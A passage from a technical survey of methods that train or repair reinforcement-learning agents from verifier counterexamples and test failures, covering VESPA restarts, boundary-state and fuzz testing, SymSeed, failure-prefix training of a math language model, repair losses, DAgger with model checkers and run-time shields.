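Both methods found a complete proof in 42 pairs, VESPA after 2.2 rounds on average and the control after 2.7. VESPA alone succeeded in 11 pairs, the control alone in 4, and neither in 3. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 percent of the time. The 60 runs also started from only six differently trained trees. VESPA was probably faster, but the difference in final success could be due to chance.

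Almost all of that difference comes from the unpruned trees, where VESPA found 27 proofs and the control 21, compared with 26 and 25 for pruned trees. On CartPole, VESPA's advantage was instead larger with pruned trees. The team found no significant effect of pruning in either task, so these differences are more likely random variation than a sign that VESPA suits one kind of tree.

The control's strong result is less surprising here than on CartPole. These trees had trained for only 1 million steps, so five rounds could add 50 percent more training, and the higher return suggests that they had still been learning. Ordinary practice alone raised the proved share from 55.7 to 85.9 percent in one round.

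Since the lookback equals the full 200 steps, every counterexample region lies in the original start set. VESPA therefore adds no new start states on this task. It only gives more episodes to starts that it has not yet proved successful, much as evaluation-based weighting does on Racetrack, but with a verifier's yes or no in place of a measured probability. If u is the unproved share of the start set, the chance that an episode begins there is

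0.5 + 0.5 · u

At first, u is 0.443, so unproved starts get 72 percent of the episodes instead of 44, or 1.6 times their normal share. When only 1 percent of starts remain unproved, they get 50.5 percent of the episodes, about 50 times their normal share. With the settings used on Racetrack, evaluation-based weighting can raise a region's share at most sixfold. VESPA's growing concentration on unproved starts may explain why the two methods had similar averages after the first round, but VESPA completed more of the proofs in the second.

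On this task, simulation could probably have supplied nearly the same start regions, since almost every region without a proof contained a real failure. A few simulated episodes from each interval might have worked about as well as the verifier for choosing where to practise. The verifier is still needed for the final proof and to show that no start position has been overlooked.

### False counterexamples during training

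Many of the CartPole counterexamples may be false, since most of the alarms that the team rechecked with smaller boxes turned out to be false. König and colleagues argue that false counterexamples either did not occur or did too little harm to matter, because training with counterexamples clearly worked better than training without them. But this comparison shows only that the mixture of real and false counterexamples was useful, not how much better the real ones would have done alone.

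Each region gets an equal share of the practice, so the more false counterexamples there are, the more practice they waste. If the verifier returns one region with a real failure and nine false ones, the false ones take up 45 percent of all training episodes and the real one gets 5 percent.

The region may also contain states that the agent can never reach from a permitted start. CartPole's simulator can load these states, but training on them uses some of the tree's limited capacity. The tree has at most 128 leaves, so adjusting a threshold to handle an unreachable state may make it less suitable for reachable ones.

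False alarms also affect which trees the loop keeps. Suppose fine-tuning removes a real failure at step 60, but the new thresholds make the verifier's boxes looser and cause a false alarm at step 55. The loop discards the new tree, although it is safer. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) addresses this by using a verifier to protect start regions that already work and sampling to judge repairs. A region counts as repaired if every start in a random sample from it succeeds. This accepts real repairs that a conservative verifier would reject, but it leaves those regions without a proof.

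One could apply the same idea to VESPA's training starts by simulating some episodes from each counterexample region and dropping the regions where none fails. This would have removed very little on MountainCarContinuous. On CartPole it could save a good deal of training, but it might also drop regions containing the rare failures that justify using a verifier. Keeping a small share of training episodes for regions with no simulated failures would reduce that risk.

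False alarms may even help. A box that only seems to reach the unsafe states often comes from a policy that passes close to them or switches actions frequently. Training from that box could push the tree towards wider safety margins, which would make its safety easier to prove. The experiments don't test this, but it could explain why training on many false counterexamples still led to longer proofs.

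### Known dynamics, small state spaces and the missing CartPole proof

Reachability analysis already requires the rule that gives the next state. To go backward, VESPA also needs the inverse of this rule, which gives the earlier state from the later state and the action. Both are available for CartPole and MountainCarContinuous, whose rules are short and contain no randomness. For a simulator with contact between objects, the inverse may not be unique, since a ball at rest on the floor could have fallen from any height. In such cases it would be easier to store the states of a simulated episode and return to one of them, as SEA-Nav does, but this first requires an episode that fails.

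The number of state variables is another obstacle. MountainCarContinuous has two, position and velocity, and the car always starts at rest, so only the starting position needs to be divided into intervals. Even so, the team used 16,384 intervals, and the median verification took 23 seconds. If the starting velocity also varied and were divided as finely, there would be about 268 million start regions.

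On CartPole, all four state variables vary at the start, and no run produced a proof for all 200 steps. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory while extending its proof. The team excluded 13 training seeds because the verifier ran out of memory before it found any violation, so those trees were never fine-tuned. VESPA cannot help such a tree because it has neither a proof nor a counterexample to train on. The same problem occurs after successful fine-tuning, when the tree has become safe for more steps than the verifier can check.

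Dividing CartPole's start set into smaller boxes and verifying them one at a time would use less memory and cause fewer false alarms. But if each of 10,000 boxes took the usual three minutes, checking one tree would take 500 hours, and VESPA has to check a new tree in every round.

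## Start states from testing and program analysis

VESPA's verifier ran out of memory on a toy problem with four state variables. Testing doesn't produce a proof and usually needs only a simulator, so it can handle much larger tasks. Some methods choose start states from the environment's rules or the simulator's code, without considering the agent.

### Boundary states from a search with backtracking

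In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) search for *boundary states* and test agents there. A boundary state is recoverable but has at least one action that can lead to an irrecoverable state. The car in the narrow corridor, moving at speed 2 with a wall three cells ahead, is in a boundary state because a crash becomes unavoidable if its brakes fail.

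A depth-first search finds such states without using the agent:

1. From the start, try one action after another and follow each path as deep as it goes.
2. After a violation, return to the previous state and try a different action there. If every action has failed, go back one state further.
3. Stop on reaching the goal. The successful path is the *reference trace*.
4. Mark every state on this trace where the search had to abandon a failed branch. These are the boundary states.

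In a random environment, the search repeats each action until it has probably seen every outcome. If the rarest outcome has probability p, n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a confidence of c requires

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and 90 percent confidence, that means 22 attempts at every action in every state.

Boundary states would make good start states because they are close to danger, and the reference trace shows that escape is possible, at least with luck. But the search can mislabel states. It never enters a state twice, so in a maze it also turns back from a harmless dead end whose only exit leads through squares it has already visited, and it would then mark the entrance as a boundary state. The search also finds only the dangers along a single route.

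Each test replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then lets the agent take over. The test fails if a violation occurs within a set number of steps after that. Replaying actions avoids loading a saved state, but as with Go-Explore's recordings, the replay may miss the intended state on slippery ground, where the same actions can have different results.

The team tested agents trained to play Super Mario Bros., counting the loss of a life as a violation. After 80,000 training episodes, an agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10 percent of the boundary tests, and one with the largest choice of actions failed about 38 percent. Tests that started slightly before and after the boundary states revealed failures that the basic tests had missed. The agents did best at the early boundary states, which they had visited most often. Starting some training episodes further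 into the level could correct this imbalance, but the team did not retrain the agents.

Training took several days on a computing cluster, while the search took a few minutes on a laptop. Agents with higher rewards tended to fail fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.7, so reward was a useful but incomplete guide to safety.

### Repairing a policy with fuzz-testing data

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, a 2024 follow-up by Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, uses the failures to choose which recorded examples to retrain the agent on. It doesn't reset episodes to the failing states.

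The examples come from *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that generates many varied inputs. The fuzzer starts with the reference trace and inserts, removes or replaces actions, or joins parts of two traces. It favours variants that earn high rewards or reach new states. Fuzzing took 5,000 simulated episodes for each level of the game.

To repair a policy, the program collects the steps of successful traces that lie near a failed test. It trains the network on a mixture of these steps and the agent's own experience, gradually raising the share of successful examples from zero to one half. It then runs another 5,000 ordinary training episodes. The method resembles reweighting a replay buffer more than changing the start distribution, except that the added steps come from successful traces.

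Tappler's team repaired an agent on two Mario levels and compared it with the same agent after 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training, repeating each procedure five times. On Level 3, one round of repair reduced test failures to almost zero, but the reward stayed low because the agent now died at a point that no test covered. The team added examples from near that point and gave them more weight in training. After the second round, the reward rose and the failure rate stayed low.

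On Level 4, the first round fixed most of the failures it targeted but caused new ones elsewhere, making the agent less safe overall. The second round removed most of the new failures, although one test still failed in three of the five runs. Ordinary training didn't improve safety on Level 3 and made it worse on Level 4.

The same tests selected the repair data and measured its success, so the results may overstate how much safer the agent became in general. In the first round on Level 3, a nearly perfect test result was misleading.

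The size of the improvement on a grid world with lava is also unclear. The article's text gives a failure rate of 0.16 before repair and 0.0062 afterwards, but its chart only goes up to 0.03. The first number is probably a misprint for 0.016, which would mean the failure rate fell by a factor of about 2.6 rather than 26.

### Training from bugs found by comparing states

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, use test results directly as start states. They define a *bug state* as one where the agent does worse than it could. Identifying one normally requires knowing the best possible performance, but comparing two related states can reveal a bug without that knowledge.

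Suppose state s′ is the same as state s except that one wall is missing, and every solution for s also works for s′. The best achievable value in s′ is then at least as high as in s. If V is the current policy's value and V* the best achievable one,

V*(s′) − V(s′) ≥ V*(s) − V(s′) ≥ V(s) − V(s′)

The left side is the regret in s′, and the right side requires only measurements of the current policy. If the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.8 from s but only 0.3 from the easier s′, its regret in s′ is at least 0.5. RARE's estimate can fall to zero in a state the agent has never solved. The comparison can still show regret there, unless the agent fails equally often in the harder version.

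Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, depending on the task. After every 2 percent of training, the program runs the policy several times from both states in each pair. It records a bug if the return from the easier state is lower in every matched pair of runs. This can also happen by chance. If the policy does equally well on average from both states and no returns tie, five runs from each state would give this result for about one pair in 32.

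Later episodes begin in one of the recorded bug states with probability

p = α(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing by the highest reward. The team set α to 0.5 in five tasks and 0.35 in the sixth. The rule is meant to reduce practice on bugs when training becomes unstable. But it measures stability rather than skill, so an agent that fails in the same way every time can still get close to the maximum share of bug starts.

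A state that turns up as a bug in several tests gets several entries in the list, so it is more likely to be chosen as a start state. The published algorithm never removes an entry, even after the agent has learned to handle the state.

The team compared this method with ordinary training in five runs per task, counting bugs among policies with similar rewards. The bug starts clearly reduced bugs in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and in a highway-driving task. They helped modestly in two grid worlds, and results were mixed for a road intersection and a two-legged walking robot. They also made high-reward policies somewhat less common, although some runs still produced top-performing ones.

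Eniser's team suspects that unstable training makes an agent forget the ordinary task while it practises on bugs, and that a short list of bugs leads to overfitting. The evaluation counts bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the training starts, so it can't detect overfitting to the list. A second pool, used only for evaluation, would show whether the improvement extends to other states.

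### Testing where decisions matter

Most tests are wasted if they begin where the agent can't go wrong or can't avoid failure. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, therefore rank states by how much a single decision can affect safety. Let e(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The importance of the state is

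rank(s) = max over a of e(s, a) − min over a of e(s, a)

If braking before a bend leaves a 95 percent chance of staying safe and accelerating leaves 20 percent, the state has a rank of 0.75. The rank is 0 on an open road if every action leaves the same 99 percent chance. It is also 0 directly in front of a wall if no action can prevent the crash.

The program queries the policy for its action in each of the highest-ranked states, removes all other actions in those states from its model, and recalculates the ranking. If the policy makes a dangerous choice in one state, decisions that lead to that state become more important in the next round. The search therefore moves backward from a failure to earlier decisions without being limited to a fixed number of steps.

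The program also calculates the lowest possible probability of staying safe from a given state, assuming the policy takes the worst action in every state the program has not checked. If this probability is high enough, it proves the policy safe from that state. On a slippery grid with 196 states, the program needed only 33 of one policy's decisions to classify every state. The policy met the safety requirement from 145 states and violated it from 51.

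That policy had trained from a single start state. A second policy, trained from uniformly chosen starts, was safe wherever safety was possible. This suggests that broad starts can be enough to produce a safe policy on a small grid, without failure analysis. But the comparison involves only one policy of each type, so it doesn't show how consistently broad starts would do so.

In a drone-navigation task with 25,517 states, the program also separated avoidable from unavoidable danger. At the highest wind setting, the policy was unsafe in 775 states where another policy could have been safe. These states would be good starting points for further training, but the team used them only to evaluate the policy.

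The calculation requires a complete model of the transition probabilities, and the same model can be used to find the safest action in each state. If the model is accurate, blocking dangerous actions with a shield may be easier than training the agent from important states. The ranking is probably more useful for training when the model only roughly matches the environment in which the agent will act.

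The method has handled a skiing game with about 2.2 million states. The team grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group, which reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five but could miss failures in the untested states.

### Start states from the simulator's code

SymSeed, a method from Ghaffari's (2025) thesis *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, chooses start states before the agent has learned anything. It analyses the function that calculates the next state and reward from the current state and action. It does this with *symbolic execution*, which runs a program with variables in place of specific numbers and follows both sides of each condition.

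Suppose a car at position x drives with speed v along a straight road towards a wall at position 10, and the simulator's code ends the episode if x + v ≥ 10. Symbolic execution produces two *path conditions*, x + v ≥ 10 and x + v < 10. A solver finds a state that satisfies each one, perhaps x = 9 with v = 1, and x = 2 with v = 1. SymSeed uses these as start states and makes small random changes to them to get more. The published version keeps a changed state only if the code still takes the same path.

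This can expose the agent to rare events that random starts would miss. For example, a condition for reaching the goal can lead the solver to produce a state right next to it. But the analysis covers only one step and doesn't check whether any drive could lead to the chosen state. The code may also have no separate conditions for important differences between states. CartPole's simulator branches only when an episode ends, so it gives few path conditions. Ghaffari still found an unexpected improvement there, which suggests that covering more paths may not be the only reason the method works.

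Ghaffari compared uniform starts with mixtures containing 10 to 100 percent SymSeed starts. The performance charts show selected mixtures, which favours SymSeed because it had several chances to beat a single baseline. Complete figures are available for Safari Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb two steep slopes. With a learning method called CAT-RL, the results included:

| Share of SymSeed starts | Mean reward during training | Highest reward |
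|---|---|---|
| 0% | 724 | 6,923 |
| 10% | 10,571 | 10,786 |
| 30% | 2,095 | 3,799 |
| 50% | 5,472 | 6,786 |
| 70% | 5,393 | 5,686 |
| 100% | 9,811 | 10,377 |

All ten mixtures had a higher mean reward than uniform starts, but four had a lower maximum. The results don't rise or fall steadily with the share of SymSeed starts, so it would be hard to choose a good share in advance. The thesis's conclusion also attributes a 27 percent improvement in success rate to the method, but the abstract attributes it to a separate technique for dividing the state space.

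SymSeed produces the same start states for a beginner and an expert, so it doesn't target the agent's failures. The code doesn't show which branches a particular agent handles badly. One could combine SymSeed with evaluation stages by testing the agent on an example from each path and giving it more practice on the paths where it fails.

### Working outward from the goal

A *reverse curriculum* also uses the structure of the task to choose start states. The agent starts close to the goal at first, where even random actions often succeed, and then from states further and further away. On Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states, this would replace a random search of more than 10¹⁵ steps with 49 short training stages, each starting one state further from the goal.

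Florensa's team finds the new starts by taking random actions, while *BaRC* (Ivanovic and colleagues, 2019) uses *backward reachability*. BaRC uses a simplified model of a robot's motion to calculate which states could lead to the current start region within a short time, then adds some of them to the curriculum. This calculation determines whether suitable controls exist, whereas VESPA steps backward by undoing the actions its policy actually took.

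Both reverse curricula use the agent's success rate to decide when to move on, but they select states the agent is ready to learn from, not its worst failures. A dangerous bend far beyond the current start region gets no special attention, and a state from which the agent always fails is treated as too difficult for now. Reverse curricula are therefore well suited to an agent that can't yet find the goal, but less suited to finding the last few failures of an agent that usually succeeds.

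### Restarting language models from failed partial solutions

Once a language model answers most of its mathematical training questions correctly, it learns little more from them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) makes these questions useful again by starting the model partway through one of its own wrong answers.

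In this setting, the state is the question plus the text written so far, so a reset only requires supplying that text. The training method samples 16 answers to a question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all 16 are correct, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from them. This happens 44 percent of the time (0.95¹⁶) when the model's accuracy on the question is 95 percent, but almost never when it is 50 percent.

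Kim's team used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7,500 questions from MATH, a standard collection of problems. The procedure was as follows:

1. Sample 128 answers to each question, and keep the 2,147 questions with 121 to 127 correct answers.
2. Take one wrong answer to each and cut it off after 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of its length.
3. Let the model continue from each of these *prefixes* several times, and choose the one from which its accuracy is closest to 50 percent.
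4. Train the model to continue from the chosen prefixes, rewarding correct final answers.

The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, always starting from the question alone.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 questions | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions | 40.7% |
| The same questions with failed prefixes | 44.5% |
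| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| Failed prefixes and the less reliable MATH questions | 42.3% |

In the comparison on the same 2,147 questions, changing only the start states raised accuracy by 3.8 points. The gain carried over to complete questions, even though every training episode began in a failed solution. Adding ordinary questions reduced the gain, so keeping some ordinary starts doesn't always help, although the added questions were also different from the original 2,147.

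The exact cut-off point mattered little. Cutting every wrong answer at its midpoint, without measuring the accuracy from each prefix, gave 44.3 percent. This reduces the computation, but finding the failures still required sampling 960,000 answers. Repeating the procedure with the improved model's own mistakes raised the average to 45.0 percent, but continuing with the old prefixes brought no gain.

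Kim and colleagues also measured how the models continued from right and wrong beginnings on 131 questions:

| Training | Question alone | First 30% of a wrong answer | First 30% of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Nearly solved questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| New medium-difficulty questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failed prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

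The model trained on failed prefixes was better at recovering from mistakes but worse at continuing correct prefixes, because it had learned to depart from partial solutions even when they were good. Training on a mixture of failed and correct prefixes might reduce this side effect. Each model continued its own earlier answers, so the prefixes differed between models, which may explain some of the differences in results. The experiments also cover only one small model and one subject.

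A failed prefix comes from an attempt whose wrong final answer confirms the failure, whereas a counterexample region found by a verifier may be a false alarm. But the wrong answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong, and it guarantees nothing about other attempts. The model answered 2,455 questions correctly in all 128 attempts, but a question with a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would still produce such a record about one time in 20. A verifier's proof, by contrast, rules out failure up to its horizon.

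## Training on counterexamples without changing the start states

When a test or verifier finds a failure, the designer can respond without making it a start state. They can correct the network's output there, add a penalty or loss, divide the state space more finely, ask an expert for the right action, or block dangerous actions while the agent is in use. These methods differ most in how they handle a mistake that comes well before its consequences.

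Suppose a car approaches a corner at 12 m/s and leaves the road if it enters at more than 6 m/s. The driver makes a decision every tenth of a second, and full braking slows the car by 5 m/s². Slowing to 6 m/s then takes

(12² − 6²) / (2 · 5) = 10.8 metres

or nine steps at the original speed. A driver who starts to brake ten steps before the corner gets round it, while one who starts five steps before it still enters at 9.2 m/s. At the corner itself no action helps, because one step of braking removes only 0.5 m/s.

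### Repairing single decisions

*Counterexample-guided repair* is a general technique for neural networks. It works with the same input-output properties as open-loop verification. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study it as a loop:

1. Change the network so that its output is acceptable for every counterexample found so far, at the smallest cost in performance.
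2. Search the whole input region for another counterexample.
3. If there is none, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to the first step.

If the verifier never misses a counterexample and the loop stops, the network meets the property everywhere in the region, but the loop may not stop. Suppose a braking force θ must be at least x for every load x from 0 to 1, and each repair picks the smallest force that is enough for the loads found so far. If θ starts at 0 and the verifier always returns the load halfway between θ and 1, the repairs produce forces of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, without end. If the verifier instead returns the worst violation, x = 1, the loop stops after one repair.

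Boetius and colleagues prove that repair ends for linear models and for single ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They also show that repair can go on forever for ReLU networks with an unbounded input region. It is not known whether repair always ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. In their experiments, stopping at any counterexample was consistently faster than looking for the worst one, because the longer search usually took more time than it saved in repairs.

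In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) use a loss function to correct unsafe outputs. They calculate the exact set of unsafe outputs of a ReLU network and the inputs that lead to them. They take the corner points of these sets as counterexamples, find the nearest safe output for each, and train the network to reduce the distance to it. An optional second term in the loss limits changes to the network's other outputs. One of their tests used 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, 35 of which violated at least one safety property. They report that the method can produce provably safe networks with a negligible drop in performance.

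Training on counterexamples requires someone to specify which outputs are wrong for which inputs. A rule that the driver must brake when entering the corner at more than 6 m/s is easy to write, but the car could still leave the road even if the network provably followed it. The useful rule is that the driver must brake when travelling at 12 m/s with 12 metres left before the corner, and writing it requires working out the stopping distance first.

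For reinforcement learning agents, Yang and colleagues replace the distance loss with a penalty and also change the start states. Their verifier calculates the set of states in which the agent would choose an unsafe action, and they start one training episode at each corner point of that set. An unsafe action during the episode brings a penalty, normally equal to the lowest reward in the agent's earlier experience. Training batches mix old and new records, and the loop repeats until the agent passes verification. Unlike VESPA, the method has no lookback, but this matters less here because the violation is the action itself, and an agent that starts in such a state can still choose a different action.

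A penalty in the reward can also influence earlier decisions, because it lowers the return from the steps that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 at the corner lowers the return from ten steps earlier by about 90. But the penalty doesn't make the agent approach the corner more often, so if fast approaches are rare, they still have little influence on ordinary training.

### A loss on verified bounds

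A loss can act on the whole drive instead of one decision if the verifier's calculation is differentiable. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, represent the environment as a small neural network and connect it to the policy network, once for each time step. They compute a box around all states the agent can reach after k steps. If one variable must stay outside the interval from a to b, and its bounds in the box are l and u, the cost is

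max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

For example, if an obstacle occupies positions 10 to 12 and the box extends from 8 to 11, the cost is 1 · 4 = 4. If the policy drives a little slower and the box shifts to 7.5 to 10.5, the cost falls to 0.5 · 4.5 = 2.25. The cost reaches zero when the box no longer overlaps the obstacle. Because the box depends on every decision up to step k, the gradient can change a decision made ten steps earlier.

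The team starts with a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and divides the start set into small regions. It trains for safety at the first step, then the second, and so on up to a target horizon. The total loss combines the usual reinforcement learning loss with the cost of all regions that fail verification at the current step.

After each stage, Wu and colleagues add to a buffer the start regions whose boxes come close to the unsafe states or overlap them, and every later update includes the loss for those regions. This guards against forgetting, since a policy that becomes safe at step 30 might otherwise become unsafe at step 5. The published algorithm uses the buffer to calculate the loss and doesn't specify that simulated episodes start in those regions.

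A second part of the method restricts the start set. The program groups the start regions that still fail by type of violation and fine-tunes a copy of the policy on each group. It repeats this until every region has a policy with a proof, and at run time it selects the policy for the region that contains the actual start state. A copy can forget how to handle other regions without harm, because the original policy still handles the regions where it was safe. Using several policies also avoids the compromise that limited capacity would force on a single one. On the three drone tasks, a single policy had proofs for 97.6, 96.9 and 74.7 percent of the start regions, and several policies together covered all of them.

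The table compares the method with the best result among five other safe reinforcement learning methods. The number of verified steps is the longest horizon for which a proof covers the entire start set.

| Task | Verified steps, Wu | Verified steps, best other | Average reward, Wu | Average reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles in a car | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
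| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The new method's large gain in verified steps overstates the difference in safety. The other methods did not train policies to be provably safe, and a few difficult start regions are enough to end a proof. In lane following, the best of these methods still produced a policy that could be proved safe for 80 steps from 99.8 percent of the start regions. The new method also reduced reward by 44 percent on that task, though only slightly on most of the others.

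In simulation, its policies never failed within 500 steps from any of ten million sampled starts. This is strong evidence, but the CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would have about a 30 percent chance of passing a test of that size. The proofs also apply only to the neural model of the environment, which had just two layers of 6 to 16 units.

Long horizons need too much memory, so the team splits them into intervals and uses the box at the end of one interval as the input for the next. For 20 steps of lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. But the gradient then runs only through the last interval. If that interval were five steps long, the loss at the corner would directly change only the last five decisions, when it is already too late to brake. Earlier decisions might still improve because the same network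 makes them, but only indirectly.

A *certificate* is a function that is low at the start, high in the unsafe states, and must fall at every step until the agent reaches its goal. An agent that meets these conditions can't reach an unsafe state, so training can check each step separately instead of computing gradients through many steps. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a certificate network together with the policy. When a verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, the program adds several nearby points to the training data so that the networks don't learn only that one point. Once no counterexample remains, the two networks are proven to meet the conditions.

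### Refining an abstraction and training again

Trainify, a method by Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), changes how the policy divides the state space. According to König and colleagues, it groups the continuous states into finitely many *abstract states*, then trains and verifies a neural network on them. Where the network violates the safety property, Trainify divides the abstract states more finely and trains a new network from scratch.

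Suppose one abstract state contains all cars travelling at 12 m/s between 5 and 15 metres from the corner. The policy has to choose the same action for all of them. Even if it brakes, the verifier can't rule out a failure, because a car 5 metres away will leave the road. Splitting this state at 11 metres lets the verifier prove that a car in the farther part can slow down in time. If the verifier then finds that the policy doesn't brake there, the policy can learn to brake in that narrower state during the new training run.

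Refinement therefore helps when a coarse division causes the failure or prevents a proof. The abstraction must be safe, meaning that its transitions cover everything the real system can do. A successful proof then applies to every state in the groups. But the number of groups can grow quickly with the number of state variables, and each retraining discards the old policy. The new policy gets no extra practice in the failing region unless the training method also changes the start distribution.

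*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares Trainify with Reintrainer, which uses verification results to adjust the reward. Reintrainer needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but it took longer to train than ordinary reinforcement learning. Trainify should verify faster because it can treat the network as a black box. The comparison suggests that changing the reward can require less experience than repeated retraining, but neither method restarts from counterexamples.

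### Asking an expert for the right action

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains a policy to imitate an expert. It lets the policy act, records the states it gets into, asks the expert for the right action in each, and adds the answers to the training data. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, use a model checker as the expert and add only the states where the network's output differs clearly from the expert's. (MCTS is Monte Carlo tree search, which plans a move by simulating many possible continuations.)

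Their main test was Pac-Man, where the player collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts. For each possible move, the model checker calculates the highest probability of surviving the next eight steps. In each round, they simulated 4,000 games with the current network, all from the usual start. They added a state to the training data if the network's estimate for any move was off by more than 0.2, then retrained the network.

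After five rounds, a player who followed the network survived 300 steps in 58 percent of games. The model checker did so in 70 percent, and a network trained on the same number of randomly generated positions did so in 18 percent. The team also trained a network to imitate a tree search that won 87 percent of its games. That network won 64 percent, compared with 15 percent for a network trained on random positions.

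These differences are large, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from selecting the states where the network is wrong. Ordinary DAgger also collects states from the policy's own games, and the team didn't test a version that keeps all of them. An estimate that is off by 0.2 also isn't necessarily a failure, since the network may still choose the best move.

The method doesn't guarantee safety, and a policy that imitates an expert usually has the same weaknesses as the expert. On Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses slippery ice, the exact expert reached the goal in 93 percent of games and its imitator in 81 percent. An expert based on tree search reached it in 77 percent, and its imitator in 69 percent.

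An expert must also look far enough ahead. Nine steps before the corner is the driver's last chance to brake. A model checker that looks only eight steps ahead would rate coasting and braking as equally safe there, because neither takes the car to the corner in that time. With a longer horizon, it would recommend braking. But DAgger can query the expert about this state only if the policy reaches it in a simulated drive, so a very rare approach may never enter the data. The robot-arm method ESCAPE avoids this problem for collisions it has already found, because it works backward from them directly.

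### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield leaves the policy unchanged and restricts or replaces its actions during use. For the corner, a simple shield can be based on the stopping distance. With the car at speed v and distance d from the corner, it can still slow down in time if

v² ≤ 36 + 10d

At 12 m/s and 12 metres, 144 is less than 156, so the driver may coast for another step. At 10.8 metres, both sides of the condition equal 144. Another step of coasting would break it, so the shield applies the brakes. The shield prevents the failure without training, even if the driver has never approached this corner.

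Such a condition is hard to compute for a complicated system. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a short control program alongside the neural policy and proves that the program keeps the system within a safe set. The neural policy acts as long as its next action would keep the system inside this set, and otherwise the program takes over. The method uses counterexamples to improve the program instead of the network. The study found that even a pendulum that has to stay upright is difficult to control safely with a single linear program.

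In random environments, a shield can set a limit on risk instead. Chakraborty and colleagues allow a move only if its highest possible survival probability is at least a fraction t of the best move's. If braking leaves a 95 percent chance of survival, coasting 88 percent and accelerating 20 percent, then t = 0.9 gives a threshold of 85.5 percent and blocks only accelerating. Their method calculates the probabilities from the current position during play, so it doesn't have to construct the entire state space beforehand, as a full probabilistic shield does.

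On Pac-Man, this calculation added 8 seconds to each decision, and the player survived in 90 percent of games. The trained network gave its estimates in 3 milliseconds, but the survival rate fell to 71 percent when the search used them in the same way. The network was fast enough for the search to use at every step of its planning, which raised the win rate to 87 percent, compared with 55 percent without safety advice. Creating and training the network took 9,000 processor hours, so it saves computing time only after about 4 million decisions.

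König and colleagues point out that a shield moves the verification problem to the shield, which must be provably safe and stay in place for as long as the agent is in use. If someone removes the shield, the policy may still make the same mistake. Shields can also be combined with restarts, since the states in which the shield often intervenes would be obvious places to start extra training episodes.

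### When a new start state is the better choice

The corner example shows what each method requires and how it would correct the driver.

| Method | What the designer has to supply | What happens before the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of single outputs | A rule that the driver must brake at this speed and distance | The network learns to brake wherever the rule applies |
| Loss on verified bounds | A differentiable model of the car | The gradient changes every braking decision it reaches |
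| Refined abstraction | A model of the car and time for retraining | The policy can distinguish distances where braking works from those where it is too late |
| Expert labels | An expert that looks far enough ahead | The network learns to brake in the states it has visited |
| Shield | A verified condition and a safe fallback | The shield brakes if the driver doesn't |
| Restart | A simulator that can load the state, and a lookback of at least nine steps | The driver has to discover by trial and error that braking works |

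Restarting is most useful when a simulator can load the state, nobody knows the right action, and the failure results from a series of decisions. It doesn't require differentiating the environment, and the new policy works without a shield. The simulator also supplies the consequences of each action, so the designer doesn't have to work out which action caused the failure.

But a restart only gives the agent a chance to learn. From 12 metres before the corner, the driver has to brake almost without interruption for 1.2 seconds, or twelve steps. An agent choosing randomly between braking, coasting and accelerating would manage this less than once in 100,000 episodes. Longer lookbacks leave more room for error, and a reward for entering the corner more slowly would help. If an expert can supply the right action, training on that action is probably much faster.

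If the reward doesn't discourage the failure, the designer should change the reward or add a constraint rather than give the agent extra practice. If even one failure in use is unacceptable, the agent needs a proof or a shield, however it was trained. A verified-bound loss is attractive when an accurate differentiable model is available, because training directly optimizes the bound used in the proof.

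No study compares these uses with the same initial policy and counterexamples. VESPA's control tests only whether counterexample starts are better than ordinary ones. Kresse and colleagues come closest by comparing ReachECO with PPO restarts, but those restarts used a different reward. A fair comparison would have to count the resources used by the verifier, the expert and the model as well as the training episodes, and test every policy from both the original starts and new failure states.
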